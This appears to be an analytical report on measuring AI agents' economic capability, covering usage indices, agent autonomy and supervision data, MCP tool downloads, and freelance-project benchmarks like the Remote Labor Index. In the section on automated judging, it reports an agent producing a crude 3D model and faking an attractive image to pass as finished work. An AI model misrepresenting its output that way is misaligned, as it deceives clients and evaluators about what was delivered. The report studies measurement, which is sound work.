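In April 2026 Anthropic began asking users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Respondents chose one of five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all", for the present and for 12 months ahead. Nearly six in ten chose a higher band for 12 months ahead than for the present, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. People in highly exposed occupations expected about as much further progress as everyone else.

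Respondents' estimates of the share of their work that AI could do now are above their occupation's observed exposure and below its theoretical exposure. Observed exposure may be lower because it misses some of what AI can do, but it also counts only tasks that people already do with Claude, while the survey asked what AI *could* do. Theoretical exposure sets a lower bar than the survey, because a model can meet it by halving the time a task takes, even if it can't do the task alone.

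The respondents differed from typical workers. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users and kept those who chose to respond and had at least five sessions between mid-May and early June, about 9,700 people. About 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of US workers, and another 23% in management, which employs 7%. Only 12% were women. People who delegated more to Claude gave higher estimates of what AI could do, perhaps because they had seen it finish whole tasks, or because people who already think AI is capable delegate more. Respondents with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year of work.

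This survey may be most useful because Anthropic can repeat it. If respondents across many occupations sharply raised their estimates within a few months, that would be a sign of a capability jump, and the evidence wouldn't depend on matching transcripts to tasks. Anthropic would need to survey the same individuals each time, though, because a change in who responds could produce the same rise.

### Why the API's automation share fell

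In the February 2026 sample, the API's automation share dropped sharply while agents were spreading. A trade-press article, PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*, attributes the drop to a shift in how workflows are classified. *Learning curves* doesn't give a cause in its main text, but it describes a change that could explain the drop. Claude Code had grown to a large share of the sampled API traffic, and it splits a job into many small calls, each of which Anthropic samples and labels separately.

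A programmer might tell Claude Code to repair a program and leave it to work alone for an hour, during which it makes 50 calls to read files, run tests and revise the code. A classifier given only the twentieth call, which contains some code, a test result and a request for changes, may label it as collaboration rather than automation. If this happened often, agents' greater independence would have *lowered* the measured automation share. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Anthropic could test it by joining the calls from each session and labeling the session as a whole.

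Changes in products can have a similar effect on Claude.ai. Anthropic added file creation, memory between conversations and tools for customising workflows before the November sample, and it suggests that these encouraged people to collaborate more. The mid-2026 report found that people ask for similar blog posts in chat and in Claude Code, but the median chat has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt. If bloggers switched from chat to Claude Code, delegation would rise even if the same model did the writing.

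The people in the sample change too. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November to 12% in February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. They asked about sports results and home maintenance, which helped to lower the average wage attached to Claude.ai tasks from $49.30 an hour to $47.90. This drop does not mean that Claude became less capable.

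### When the model labels its own work

Anthropic uses Claude for the labelling mainly so that it can study private conversations without having people read them. It sometimes changes the model that does the labelling, and for the November report it replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes the effect of such changes as generally modest, but the fall it measured in the automation share was also modest, at four points. Relabelling the August sample with the new model would have shown how much of the fall came from the change of model.

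The success rates are harder to interpret because Claude is grading Claude's work. A model that misses a mistake while doing a task may miss it again when grading the transcript, which would make the success rate too high. A later model might detect more mistakes and record fewer successes, so measured success could fall even as capability improved.

Anthropic checked the new measures by comparing Claude's ratings with a researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai transcripts. These came from users who had sent feedback, which gave Anthropic permission to read them. For the API, it used internal and synthetic examples. Neither set represents ordinary traffic, and Anthropic claims only that the measures are right in direction. That is enough to show that Claude succeeds less often at longer tasks, but not that its success rate rose by three points. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in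 the results, and outsiders can't relabel the transcripts because they are private. A simple check would be to have another developer's model label the same sample.

### Other providers and a survey of workers

OpenAI and Microsoft have released similar task data, but neither has published a series like Anthropic's. OpenAI followed a 2025 study of ChatGPT with a public dataset called Signals in February 2026. Microsoft released data with a 2025 study of its Copilot assistant and, according to Bick and colleagues, hasn't updated them. Google has matched its Gemini conversations to O\*NET but keeps the task-level data private. OpenAI classifies single messages, while Anthropic assigns each conversation to one task and Microsoft may divide a conversation among several.

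Bick and colleagues compared these sources with their own survey of US workers. In four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, each with about 5,000 adults, they showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they performed and which they used AI for. They then calculated each task's share of all AI use. The survey results had a correlation of 0.34 with Anthropic's data, 0.11 with OpenAI's and 0.10 with Microsoft's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Correlations between the companies' datasets were not much higher, at 0.38 between Anthropic and OpenAI and 0.08 between Anthropic and Microsoft.

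Much of the disagreement comes from a few very general tasks. In OpenAI's data, 15% of ChatGPT use is classified as editing written materials, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. Lawyers and researchers also edit often, but O\*NET includes their editing in larger tasks such as drafting legal documents. A classifier that doesn't have the user's occupation can't determine which larger task the editing belongs to. If it attributes a lawyer's editing to professional editors, editors look more exposed to AI and lawyers look less exposed. This is a serious problem for observed exposure, which depends on the same kind of matching.

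The comparison is perhaps a little unfair to Anthropic, because Bick and colleagues used its data from March 2025, before any of their survey rounds. The companies' data also agree more closely on the order of tasks, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.69. Workers may under-report their use of AI in surveys, and this survey asked each person about only ten tasks. Still, the three companies' logs differ too much for any one company's to be treated as representative of the whole economy.

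Somerstep and colleagues also found little deep use of AI, with only 0.4% of occupations using it in at least three-quarters of their tasks, compared with about 4% in Anthropic's first report. Their sample was smaller, and many of its conversations were with much older models, so the true figure today could easily be higher than either.

In the worker survey, AI use was widespread but shallow. More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but no task had more than 70% of workers using it. The task explained about 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it, and the task and differences between individual workers together explained 44%. Some people use AI for nearly everything, while colleagues doing the same tasks don't use it at all. Usage could therefore keep growing for years as the second group learns from the first, even if models stopped improving.

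### Timeliness, noise and coverage

Outsiders may have to wait months for data on how people use a new model. Claude Opus 4.5 came out just after the November 2025 sample for the Anthropic Economic Index closed. The next sample ended on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic published the results on 24 March, about four months after the release. Anthropic now samples continuously, down to the hour, but in mid-November 2026 the index's page still listed 26 June as its last update.

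In the hourly data, usage also changes for reasons unrelated to capability. Personal use rises from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Daily records make it possible to adjust for weekends and deadlines, which the earlier one-week samples did not, but they don't remove the effects of new products, new users and new labellers. The Claude.ai automation share moved by four to eight points between the 2025 samples with no clear link to capability, so another change of that size would not be good evidence of a jump in capability.

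The index includes only Claude traffic that reaches Anthropic directly. The consumer data exclude employer accounts, although Anthropic has more recently released some data on enterprise use. Within these limits, the index covers an unusually wide range of work, including thousands of tasks that no benchmark tests.

The index's method is poorly suited to measuring work done by groups of agents. If the four agents in the earlier financial report example all ran on Claude through the API, the index could record their search, extraction, calculation and summary as four separate tasks. Nothing links an API request to earlier exchanges, so the index would show neither the finished report as one piece of work nor the coordination that produced it. Anthropic expects AI systems to interact more with one another, perhaps in ways that simple classifiers can't interpret. If all the calls for one job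 shared an identifier, Anthropic could at least count the jobs that groups of agents take on and compare them with what single agents attempt.

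## How independently are agents working, and with what tools?

When a user asks Claude to repair a program, Claude might work alone for half an hour or check with the user at every step, and the request alone doesn't show which happened. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) investigates this with two datasets. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, where a tool call is a single action such as running code or sending a message. The calls come from thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic could examine each one only in isolation. The second dataset comes from Claude Code. Because Anthropic makes that product, it can follow a session from beginning to end and time how long Claude works, but almost all of the work is programming.

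### How long agents work before stopping

A turn in Claude Code starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median length stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

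Anthropic focuses on these rare turns because they reflect the most ambitious uses, which makes them a sensible place to look for early signs. But a percentile this extreme depends heavily on who else is in the sample. Suppose experts account for 1% of turns, and a tenth of their turns, but nobody else's, last more than 45 minutes. Then 0.1% of all turns are that long, and the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If beginners with only shorter turns then double the total number of turns, the long ones make up only 0.05%, and the 99.9th percentile falls even though the experts' behavior hasn't changed. Something like this may have happened in early 2026, when the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January and the number of Claude Code users doubled by mid-February. Anthropic also suspects that people returning from holiday replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined tasks.

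Turn length also depends on speed. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Claude Opus 4.6 generates text 2.5 times as fast, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would take 18 minutes. An agent can also shorten a turn by starting subagents to handle parts of its job. If a job has four independent parts that take half an hour each, one agent needs two hours, but four subagents working at once need about 30 minutes. Turn length could therefore fall as a group of agents gets better at dividing its work, even though its collective capability has improved.

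### How people supervise them

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Beginners seem to check actions in advance, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something needs correcting.

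Interruptions are a poor measure of failure. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But 7% of interruptions came from users who already had enough help to continue by themselves. Claude also stops on its own, and on the most complex tasks it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupt it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, is to offer a choice between approaches. If Anthropic trained Claude to ask fewer questions, turns would get longer without Claude becoming better at programming.

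In the API data, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes detected a person where there was none. However, the true figures could also be higher, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work after it leaves the API, where Anthropic can't observe it.

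### The case for a deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant "deployment overhang", a gap between the independence that models can handle and the independence that users grant them. Claude's longest turns lengthened smoothly over time. If capability alone determined how long Claude worked, they should have jumped with each new model and stayed level in between, so the smooth growth suggests more gradual causes. Users may have come to trust Claude and given it harder jobs, and Anthropic was improving the product daily. If people can get longer turns from a model that hasn't changed, the model must have been capable of them earlier.

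That last step holds only if the longer turns succeeded. Anthropic has some evidence from its own staff that they did. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic also released better models in those months, so these figures reflect both growing trust and growing capability. Product improvements complicate the argument further, because better tools let an agent do more even if the model stays the same. If users switched to new models at different times, that may also have blurred any jumps. The smooth curve is good evidence that better models were not the only cause of longer turns, but much weaker evidence of how much more independently agents could already be working.

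Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* that the limits on agents instead reflect real weaknesses. They cite a survey of practitioners which found that 68% of agents in production take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene. They also tested models from late 2025 as customer support agents for a simulated shop that sells computer parts. Even the best, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of 150 tasks. In one case, a customer asked about graphics cards and added that the name on the account "should be set to Sarah Kim". GPT-5 took this as a request to change the name, when the customer was only identifying herself. Current models are better, so the 40% is out of date, but the objection still applies wherever agents make mistakes that a business can't accept.

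Both explanations could be right, in different fields. Programmers can run code to see if it works, so they can safely give an agent more freedom. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, and users may closely supervise a capable agent simply because its mistakes are hard to spot.

An overhang weakens the connection between capability and use, so either can change without the other. A new model might be able to work alone for a day while its users still check on it every few minutes. Or Anthropic might make automatic approval the default, and recorded independence would rise sharply overnight without any change in the model.

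### Why turn length is not a time horizon

Claude Code's turn length measures how long the agent ran, so it is not directly comparable with METR's 50% time horizons, though both are given in minutes and hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time skilled professionals need to complete it, so a time horizon measures how hard a task the agent can do with a 50% success rate.

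Anthropic contrasted METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with a 99.9th percentile of about 42 minutes in Claude Code. It acknowledged that the two aren't directly comparable, but took them together as a sign that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. But METR notes that agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete. At seven times human speed, an agent would finish a task that takes a person five hours in about 43 minutes, so the two figures could describe the same piece of work. A 50% horizon is also a strange standard for independence, since few people would leave an agent alone with a job it had an even chance of failing.

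METR's time horizon estimates have risen quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to separate the best models. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations in November. The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

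The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

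Horizons also appear to be much shorter on real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while an employee's tasks often depend on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios depend partly on the extrapolation, but if even a small part of the gap is real, comparing benchmark horizons with everyday use will greatly exaggerate the deployment overhang.

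### Requests that nobody can join together

Anthropic has no reliable way to join separate API requests into one agent's session, which is the study's most important limit as evidence about collective capability. A thousand tool calls might come from one agent building an application overnight or from a thousand agents each looking up an address. Each call includes the agent's instructions and its conversation so far, which Claude uses to judge what the agent was doing. But Anthropic can't tell which calls belong to the same job, how many agents took part or whether the job succeeded.

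The problem is worse when agents run on different companies' models. In the earlier financial report example, agent A might run on Claude, B on Gemini, C on a model on the firm's own servers, and D on GPT. Anthropic would have a record of A's instructions and final summary, Google of B's searches, and OpenAI of D's calculations, but no AI provider would have a record of C's work. Each provider would see a routine task, and only the firm could know that the pieces formed a report. If the firm bought the search results from another firm that owned B, even its own record would be incomplete.

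Even a complete record of tool calls would leave some doubt about what happened in the world, because a simulated job and a real one can produce the same log. Anthropic can see Claude order a financial trade, but it can't determine whether anyone executes it. It also believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security tests.

A shared identifier for each job would let a firm reconstruct what its own agents did. Sharing these identifiers between providers is harder, because they could reveal customers' business and personal information. Anthropic calls for industry-wide research on linking requests while protecting privacy. Providers could help detect collective capability without publishing the contents of jobs. A monthly count of completed jobs, broken down by difficulty and number of agents, would be more useful than data on unconnected tool calls, however many there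 were.

### Tools that agents can reach

Agents built on any provider's models can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so data on it can cover agents from many companies. Developers publish MCP servers, small programs that each give agents a set of tools for something like a calendar or a web browser. *How are AI agents used?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, searched GitHub for repositories described as MCP servers and added those listed in Smithery, an online registry. A language model then removed documentation and unrelated code, which reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

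The study sorts tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. The study estimates use from the monthly downloads of 3,854 of the servers on NPM and PyPI, two public libraries of software packages. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%, mainly because of tools that let agents control a browser or a whole computer. Total monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

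However, downloads measure how often a server is installed, not how often agents use it. An agent that starts on a fresh virtual machine for every job may download the same server each time, while a permanent installation counts once even if agents use it 10,000 times. The study also counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server has one tool for reading pages and nine for clicking and typing, each download would add nine uses of action tools, even if agents only read pages with it. The 65% is therefore not the share of agents' actions that change something, though the growth of action tools is large enough to be credible as a trend.

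The number of tools can also grow because they have become easier to make. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. If agents start writing their own tools whenever they need them, they may stop using public ones, and the method will stop working. This would be a serious failure for an early warning system, which should detect agents that extend their own abilities. General-purpose tools are a milder problem, because a browser tool could serve almost any purpose, while downloads of a tool for booking tickets suggest what agents are doing.

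Still, public tools can be early evidence of a precondition for new abilities. An independent developer published an MCP server for Google Calendar in December 2024, before Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to Claude.ai in April 2025 and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. The most relevant tools for collective capability let agents delegate to one another, and they form a separate category of action tool in the study's classification. A jump in their downloads, like wider support for A2A, would be a sign that more developers were connecting agents.

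### Why token volume can mislead

OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies, measures activity in tokens. *How are AI agents used?* cites its data for 2025, in which programming accounted for 58% of tokens, and tool-calling rose to about 15% of all tokens by late in the year. A marketplace like this is in some ways better placed than a single provider, because a customer's requests to several companies' models pass through one account. But it still doesn't know which requests belong to the same job, and a token is a unit of text processed rather than of work done:

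token volume = completed jobs × runs per job × tokens per run

This table follows a business that completes 1,000 jobs a month throughout. The figures are invented.

| | Runs per job | Tokens per run | Token volume | Price per million tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 | 20,000 | 20 million | $5.00 | $100 |
| A new model reasons for longer | 1 | 60,000 | 60 million | $5.00 | $300 |
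| The price then halves | 2 | 60,000 | 120 million | $2.50 | $300 |

When the price falls, the business runs every job twice and keeps the better result. Token volume is now six times its original level, but the number of completed jobs hasn't changed. The results may be better, though token counts don't measure quality either. Volume can also fall while output grows. A more efficient model that needed only 5,000 tokens per run could complete 3,000 jobs with 15 million tokens, which is three times the original work with a quarter fewer tokens.

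Messages between agents also add to token volume. To interpret a rise, an observer would need at least the number of jobs and the price, and preferably the share of tokens used for reasoning.

### What an inventory of agents adds

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* describes the supply of agents. Staufer and colleagues selected 30 that people can use without engineering skills, that can make at least three tool calls by themselves, and that come from prominent companies or attract a lot of public interest. Of these, 12 are chat applications, 5 mainly operate a browser or device, and 13 automate business workflows. The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so the index records what the products are supposed to do.

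Nearly all of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed on a way to link requests, they could monitor most of the work that these 30 products do, without needing every company that sells an agent to cooperate. Outsiders have fewer options for monitoring, because most of the agents don't by default tell the people and websites they deal with that they are AI.

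The index excludes companies' internal systems. It also excludes development frameworks and agents built for a single field, which are where engineers would be likely to assemble an unusual group of agents.

### Timeliness, noise and coverage

Download counts are the fastest of these public signals. The MCP study uses figures for February 2026 collected on 1 March, and anyone could repeat the collection every month. Anthropic published its autonomy study on 18 February 2026, weeks after the period it describes, but not as part of a regular series. Anthropic later examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The agent index describes products as of the end of December, so a change in January could go unrecorded for a year.

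Turn length involves a trade-off between seeing a change early and being sure of it. The 99.9th percentile responds to the most ambitious users, but it nearly doubled in three months without any clear jump in capability and then fell again, so another doubling would not justify an alarm. The median is so steady that a lasting rise from 45 seconds to two minutes would be remarkable, but the median would move only after ordinary users had changed their habits.

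These sources mainly cover software. Software accounts for nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's API, and no other field exceeds a few percent. Among public MCP tools, 67% are for software and IT, and they make up about 90% of server downloads. A new programming ability would therefore have a good chance of appearing in the data, but the totals would barely change even if use in insurance or logistics grew many times over.

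As in the Economic Index, privacy rules exclude some of the rarest activity. Here they remove any cluster of similar tool calls with too few calls or customers. If three firms got their agents to do something no agent had done before, the published results would omit it until enough other customers had done the same.

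## Can agents complete whole paid projects?

Usage data can show that somebody asked an agent for a floor plan, but rarely whether a client would have paid for the result. Researchers have begun to test this by giving agents complete projects that clients once commissioned from freelancers, and asking people to judge the results as a client would. The tests differ from real work because the researchers choose the projects, nobody pays for the agent's work, and the agent can't ask the client questions. But most of the projects come from real transactions, and an agent gets no credit for a job it almost finished, so the results resemble market outcomes more closely than most benchmark scores do.

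### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI launched the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in October 2025. The team recruited 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for $41 each on average (Mazeika, Gatti et al., *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). It collected 550 projects and kept 240, including a few from professionals who had published their work online.

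Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the job and the work that a professional delivered. One project was to make five short animations of a new pair of earbuds, based on a few photographs. Another was to make an interactive map of happiness scores around the world. According to the professionals, the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the means to 28.9 hours and $633. The projects total over 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000.

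Three human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

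The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time, nearly always by both rejecting. The team's audits are better evidence that the grades were accurate. The team rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had accepted. Two of the researchers also regraded 50 random projects and found no mistaken rejections, although a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 6%.

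The RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It leaves out jobs that involve physical labour, teamwork or talking with the client. It also leaves out jobs whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that evaluators can't view in a web browser. Finally, it excludes content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. Excluding them lowers the automation rate, so the rate doesn't estimate the share of all freelance work that AI can do.

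### From 2.5% to about 16%

At launch the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, completed six of the 240 projects. Those six were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the value of all the projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. In one typical failure, an agent delivered an eight-second video to a client who wanted eight minutes. The agents did best at sound effects, logos, advertisements and charts for the web.

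In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added three newer models, which this table compares with earlier leading models. The project counts are calculated from the published percentages, and the last column gives the 95% confidence interval.

| Agent | Results published | Projects completed | Automation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
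| Manus | October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% | 1–5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by February 2026 | 10 | 4.2% | 2–7% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 15 | 6.3% | 4–10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 20 | 8.3% | 5–13% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 38 | 15.8% | 12–21% |

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, gives no confidence intervals. Nobody needs one to know how an agent did on these particular projects, but anyone who wants to generalise to similar projects does. For a rate *p* measured on *n* projects,

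standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error for Fable 5 is √(0.158 × 0.842 / 240), or about 2.4 percentage points. The intervals in the table use the Wilson method, which works better for small percentages.

The rise from Manus to Fable 5 is far too large to be luck. Fable 5's 18-project lead over Opus 4.8 is also fairly secure. Even if the two had no completed project in common, a gap that large between equally good agents would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. But the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be luck, and the ranking at launch meant very little because every agent had completed between two and six projects.

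On 6 July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a score of 16.1% for Fable 5, but the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs now give 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluation covered only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, and that Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the others. Only 35 successes fit both numbers, since 35/218 is 16.1% and 35/240 is 14.6%. The later figure fits 38/240, which suggests that Fable 5 completed three of the remaining 22 projects. The difference between the 16.1% and 15.8% figures is much smaller than the sampling error.

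Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. No RLI scores for them appear to be public, so the July results may understate what agents can do now.

### How a steady improvement can look like a jump

The automation rate gives no credit for partial success, so it is a misleading guide to when agents improve. Suppose a client has ten requirements and accepts the work only if the agent meets all of them. If the agent meets each requirement 70% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of its projects. If it improves to 83%, it completes about 16%. This moderate gain in reliability raises the automation rate more than fivefold, much as the RLI's best score rose.

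The requirements of a real project aren't independent, and some matter more than others. Still, the example shows why a steep rise in the automation rate doesn't by itself imply a sudden jump in capability, and why a rate near zero is poor evidence that capability isn't improving.

The RLI has a second measure that avoids much of this problem. Evaluators compare two agents' attempts at the same project and decide which came closer to satisfying the client, even if both failed. The team turns these choices into chess-style Elo scores, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. At launch, Manus had 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 411. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones, even though nearly all of them failed nearly every project. The Elo score is probably the better series to watch for early warning while most projects still fail.

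### Better models or better conditions?

The agents tested in July had far more time, higher spending caps and better tools than those tested at launch. At launch, computer-use sessions were limited to one hour by default, and the agents spent an average of $2.34 per project, under a cap of $30. In July they had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when a job needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. The cap was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The agents also ran in Claude Code or OpenAI's equivalent, Codex CLI, and a second agent criticised their work.

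The Center for AI Safety hasn't separated the effects of these changes, but its team told Brand and Burnham that it had already extended the time limits and added more software when it tested Claude Opus 4.5. That model completed nine projects, compared with five for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at launch, so those two changes can't explain most of the later rise.

The best evidence that models improved is that Fable 5 completed 18 more projects than Opus 4.8. The team ran both in Claude Code with the same kind of critic. Fable 5's spending cap was three times as high, but the team set both caps so that most projects would finish without reaching them. The doubling from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 is harder to interpret because the conditions changed along with the model. Rerunning Opus 4.6 under the July conditions would show how much the conditions contributed, and would cost at most $12,000 in model use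 (240 × $50).

Larger budgets also weaken the link between completing a project and replacing a freelancer. If Fable 5 spent $150 on a project that a professional would do for $100, it would show that it could do the work, but a sensible client would still hire the professional. Mazeika and colleagues account for this with a measure they call "autoflation". For each project, they take the cheaper of the professional's price and the cost of an agent that completed the work, and calculate how much the total price of the collection has fallen. Autoflation therefore doesn't change when an agent completes a project for more than the professional's price.

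### Is a worker with a critic a collective?

The critic matters most for collective capability. Agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, so the Center for AI Safety has a second agent, the critic, review it as a demanding client would. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief. The worker revises until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety reports that this improves results and lets the agents use extra budget to produce better deliverables, but it doesn't compare scores with and without the critic.

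Two agents with different roles work on one job, so they are a group in a minimal sense. But Fable 5's 15.8% is evidence of collective capability only to the extent that Fable 5 would have done worse alone. A worker might get the same benefit by spending the critic's share of the budget on checking its own files. This is a serious possibility, because single agents often matched groups with the same budget in the experiments described earlier. However, an agent that has spent hours on an animation may overlook a fault that another agent notices on opening the file, and a larger budget alone might not fix that.

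A fair comparison would have three conditions, with the same model, tools and total budget in each:

- a worker that gets the whole budget and an instruction to check its own work
- a worker and a critic that share the budget
- two workers that try the project separately, with one of them choosing the better result

Someone would then have to compare the results project by project. Suppose Fable 5 completed 29 projects alone and 38 with a critic. If the 38 included all of the 29, the nine extra projects would be good evidence that the critic helped. If the pair gained 19 projects and lost 10, the totals would be the same, but the difference could easily be luck. Running each condition several times would help show whether it was, and would identify any projects that the pair completed reliably and Fable 5 never completed alone. Those projects would be evidence of a collective capability,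 although quality control is a modest example of one.

The RLI could also test more elaborate groups of agents, because its rules don't prescribe how an agent should be built. Somebody could enter a network in which one agent models the earbuds, another animates them and a third records the voice-over. The evaluators would judge the finished videos the same way, and a single agent with the same tools would provide the comparison.

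### When an AI judge replaces the client

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team tuned the judge on four earlier agents so that its overall acceptance rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then applied it to two models not used in the tuning.

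| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

From the automated scores alone, the automation rate would have appeared to rise from 3% to 18%, when it had really risen to between 6% and 8%. The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for relative comparisons. But its errors grew when new models arrived, and tuning it on old models would not have revealed that in advance.

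The Center for AI Safety says this is because judging such work requires operating professional software, which agents still do badly. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply a 3D model and realistic images of it. GPT-5.5 made a crude, malformed 3D model, so it used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shapes.

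The critic may also have contributed to the judge's overestimates. In the July runs, the worker kept revising until an AI reviewer approved the work, and work revised this way may also be rated highly by another AI reviewer, whether or not a client would like it. The team could check this by applying the judge to work that the same models produced without a critic. If the overestimates shrank, there would also be reason to doubt some of the improvements that critics appear to bring.

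OpenAI found a milder problem with its GDPval benchmark, whose automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

### Longer projects were not harder

METR's time horizons are based on the finding that software tasks which take people longer are usually harder for AI. But on the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects took the professional longer. An agent may be unable to transcribe a piece of music or playtest a game, which can be quick for a professional, yet may finish in minutes coding or digital art that would take a professional hours.

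This evidence is thin, since even the best agent's 38 successes leave only a handful in each group, and the freelancers reported the times themselves. But it is enough to show that a horizon measured on software shouldn't be applied to design or music. A model that can do ten-hour programming tasks may fail at a one-hour job in another field.

### GDPval and APEX-Agents

Two other benchmarks aim to measure economically valuable work. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI built GDPval from 30 tasks in each of 44 occupations, and the company Mercor built APEX-Agents around three well-paid professions. Brand and Burnham compared both with the RLI in a February 2026 report published by the research group Epoch AI.

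| | RLI | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Kind of work | design, video, audio, architecture | mostly research and writing | banking, consulting, corporate law |
| Origin | mostly past freelance projects | written by professionals | written by professionals |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Material the agent gets | only what it needs | only what it needs | many irrelevant files as well |
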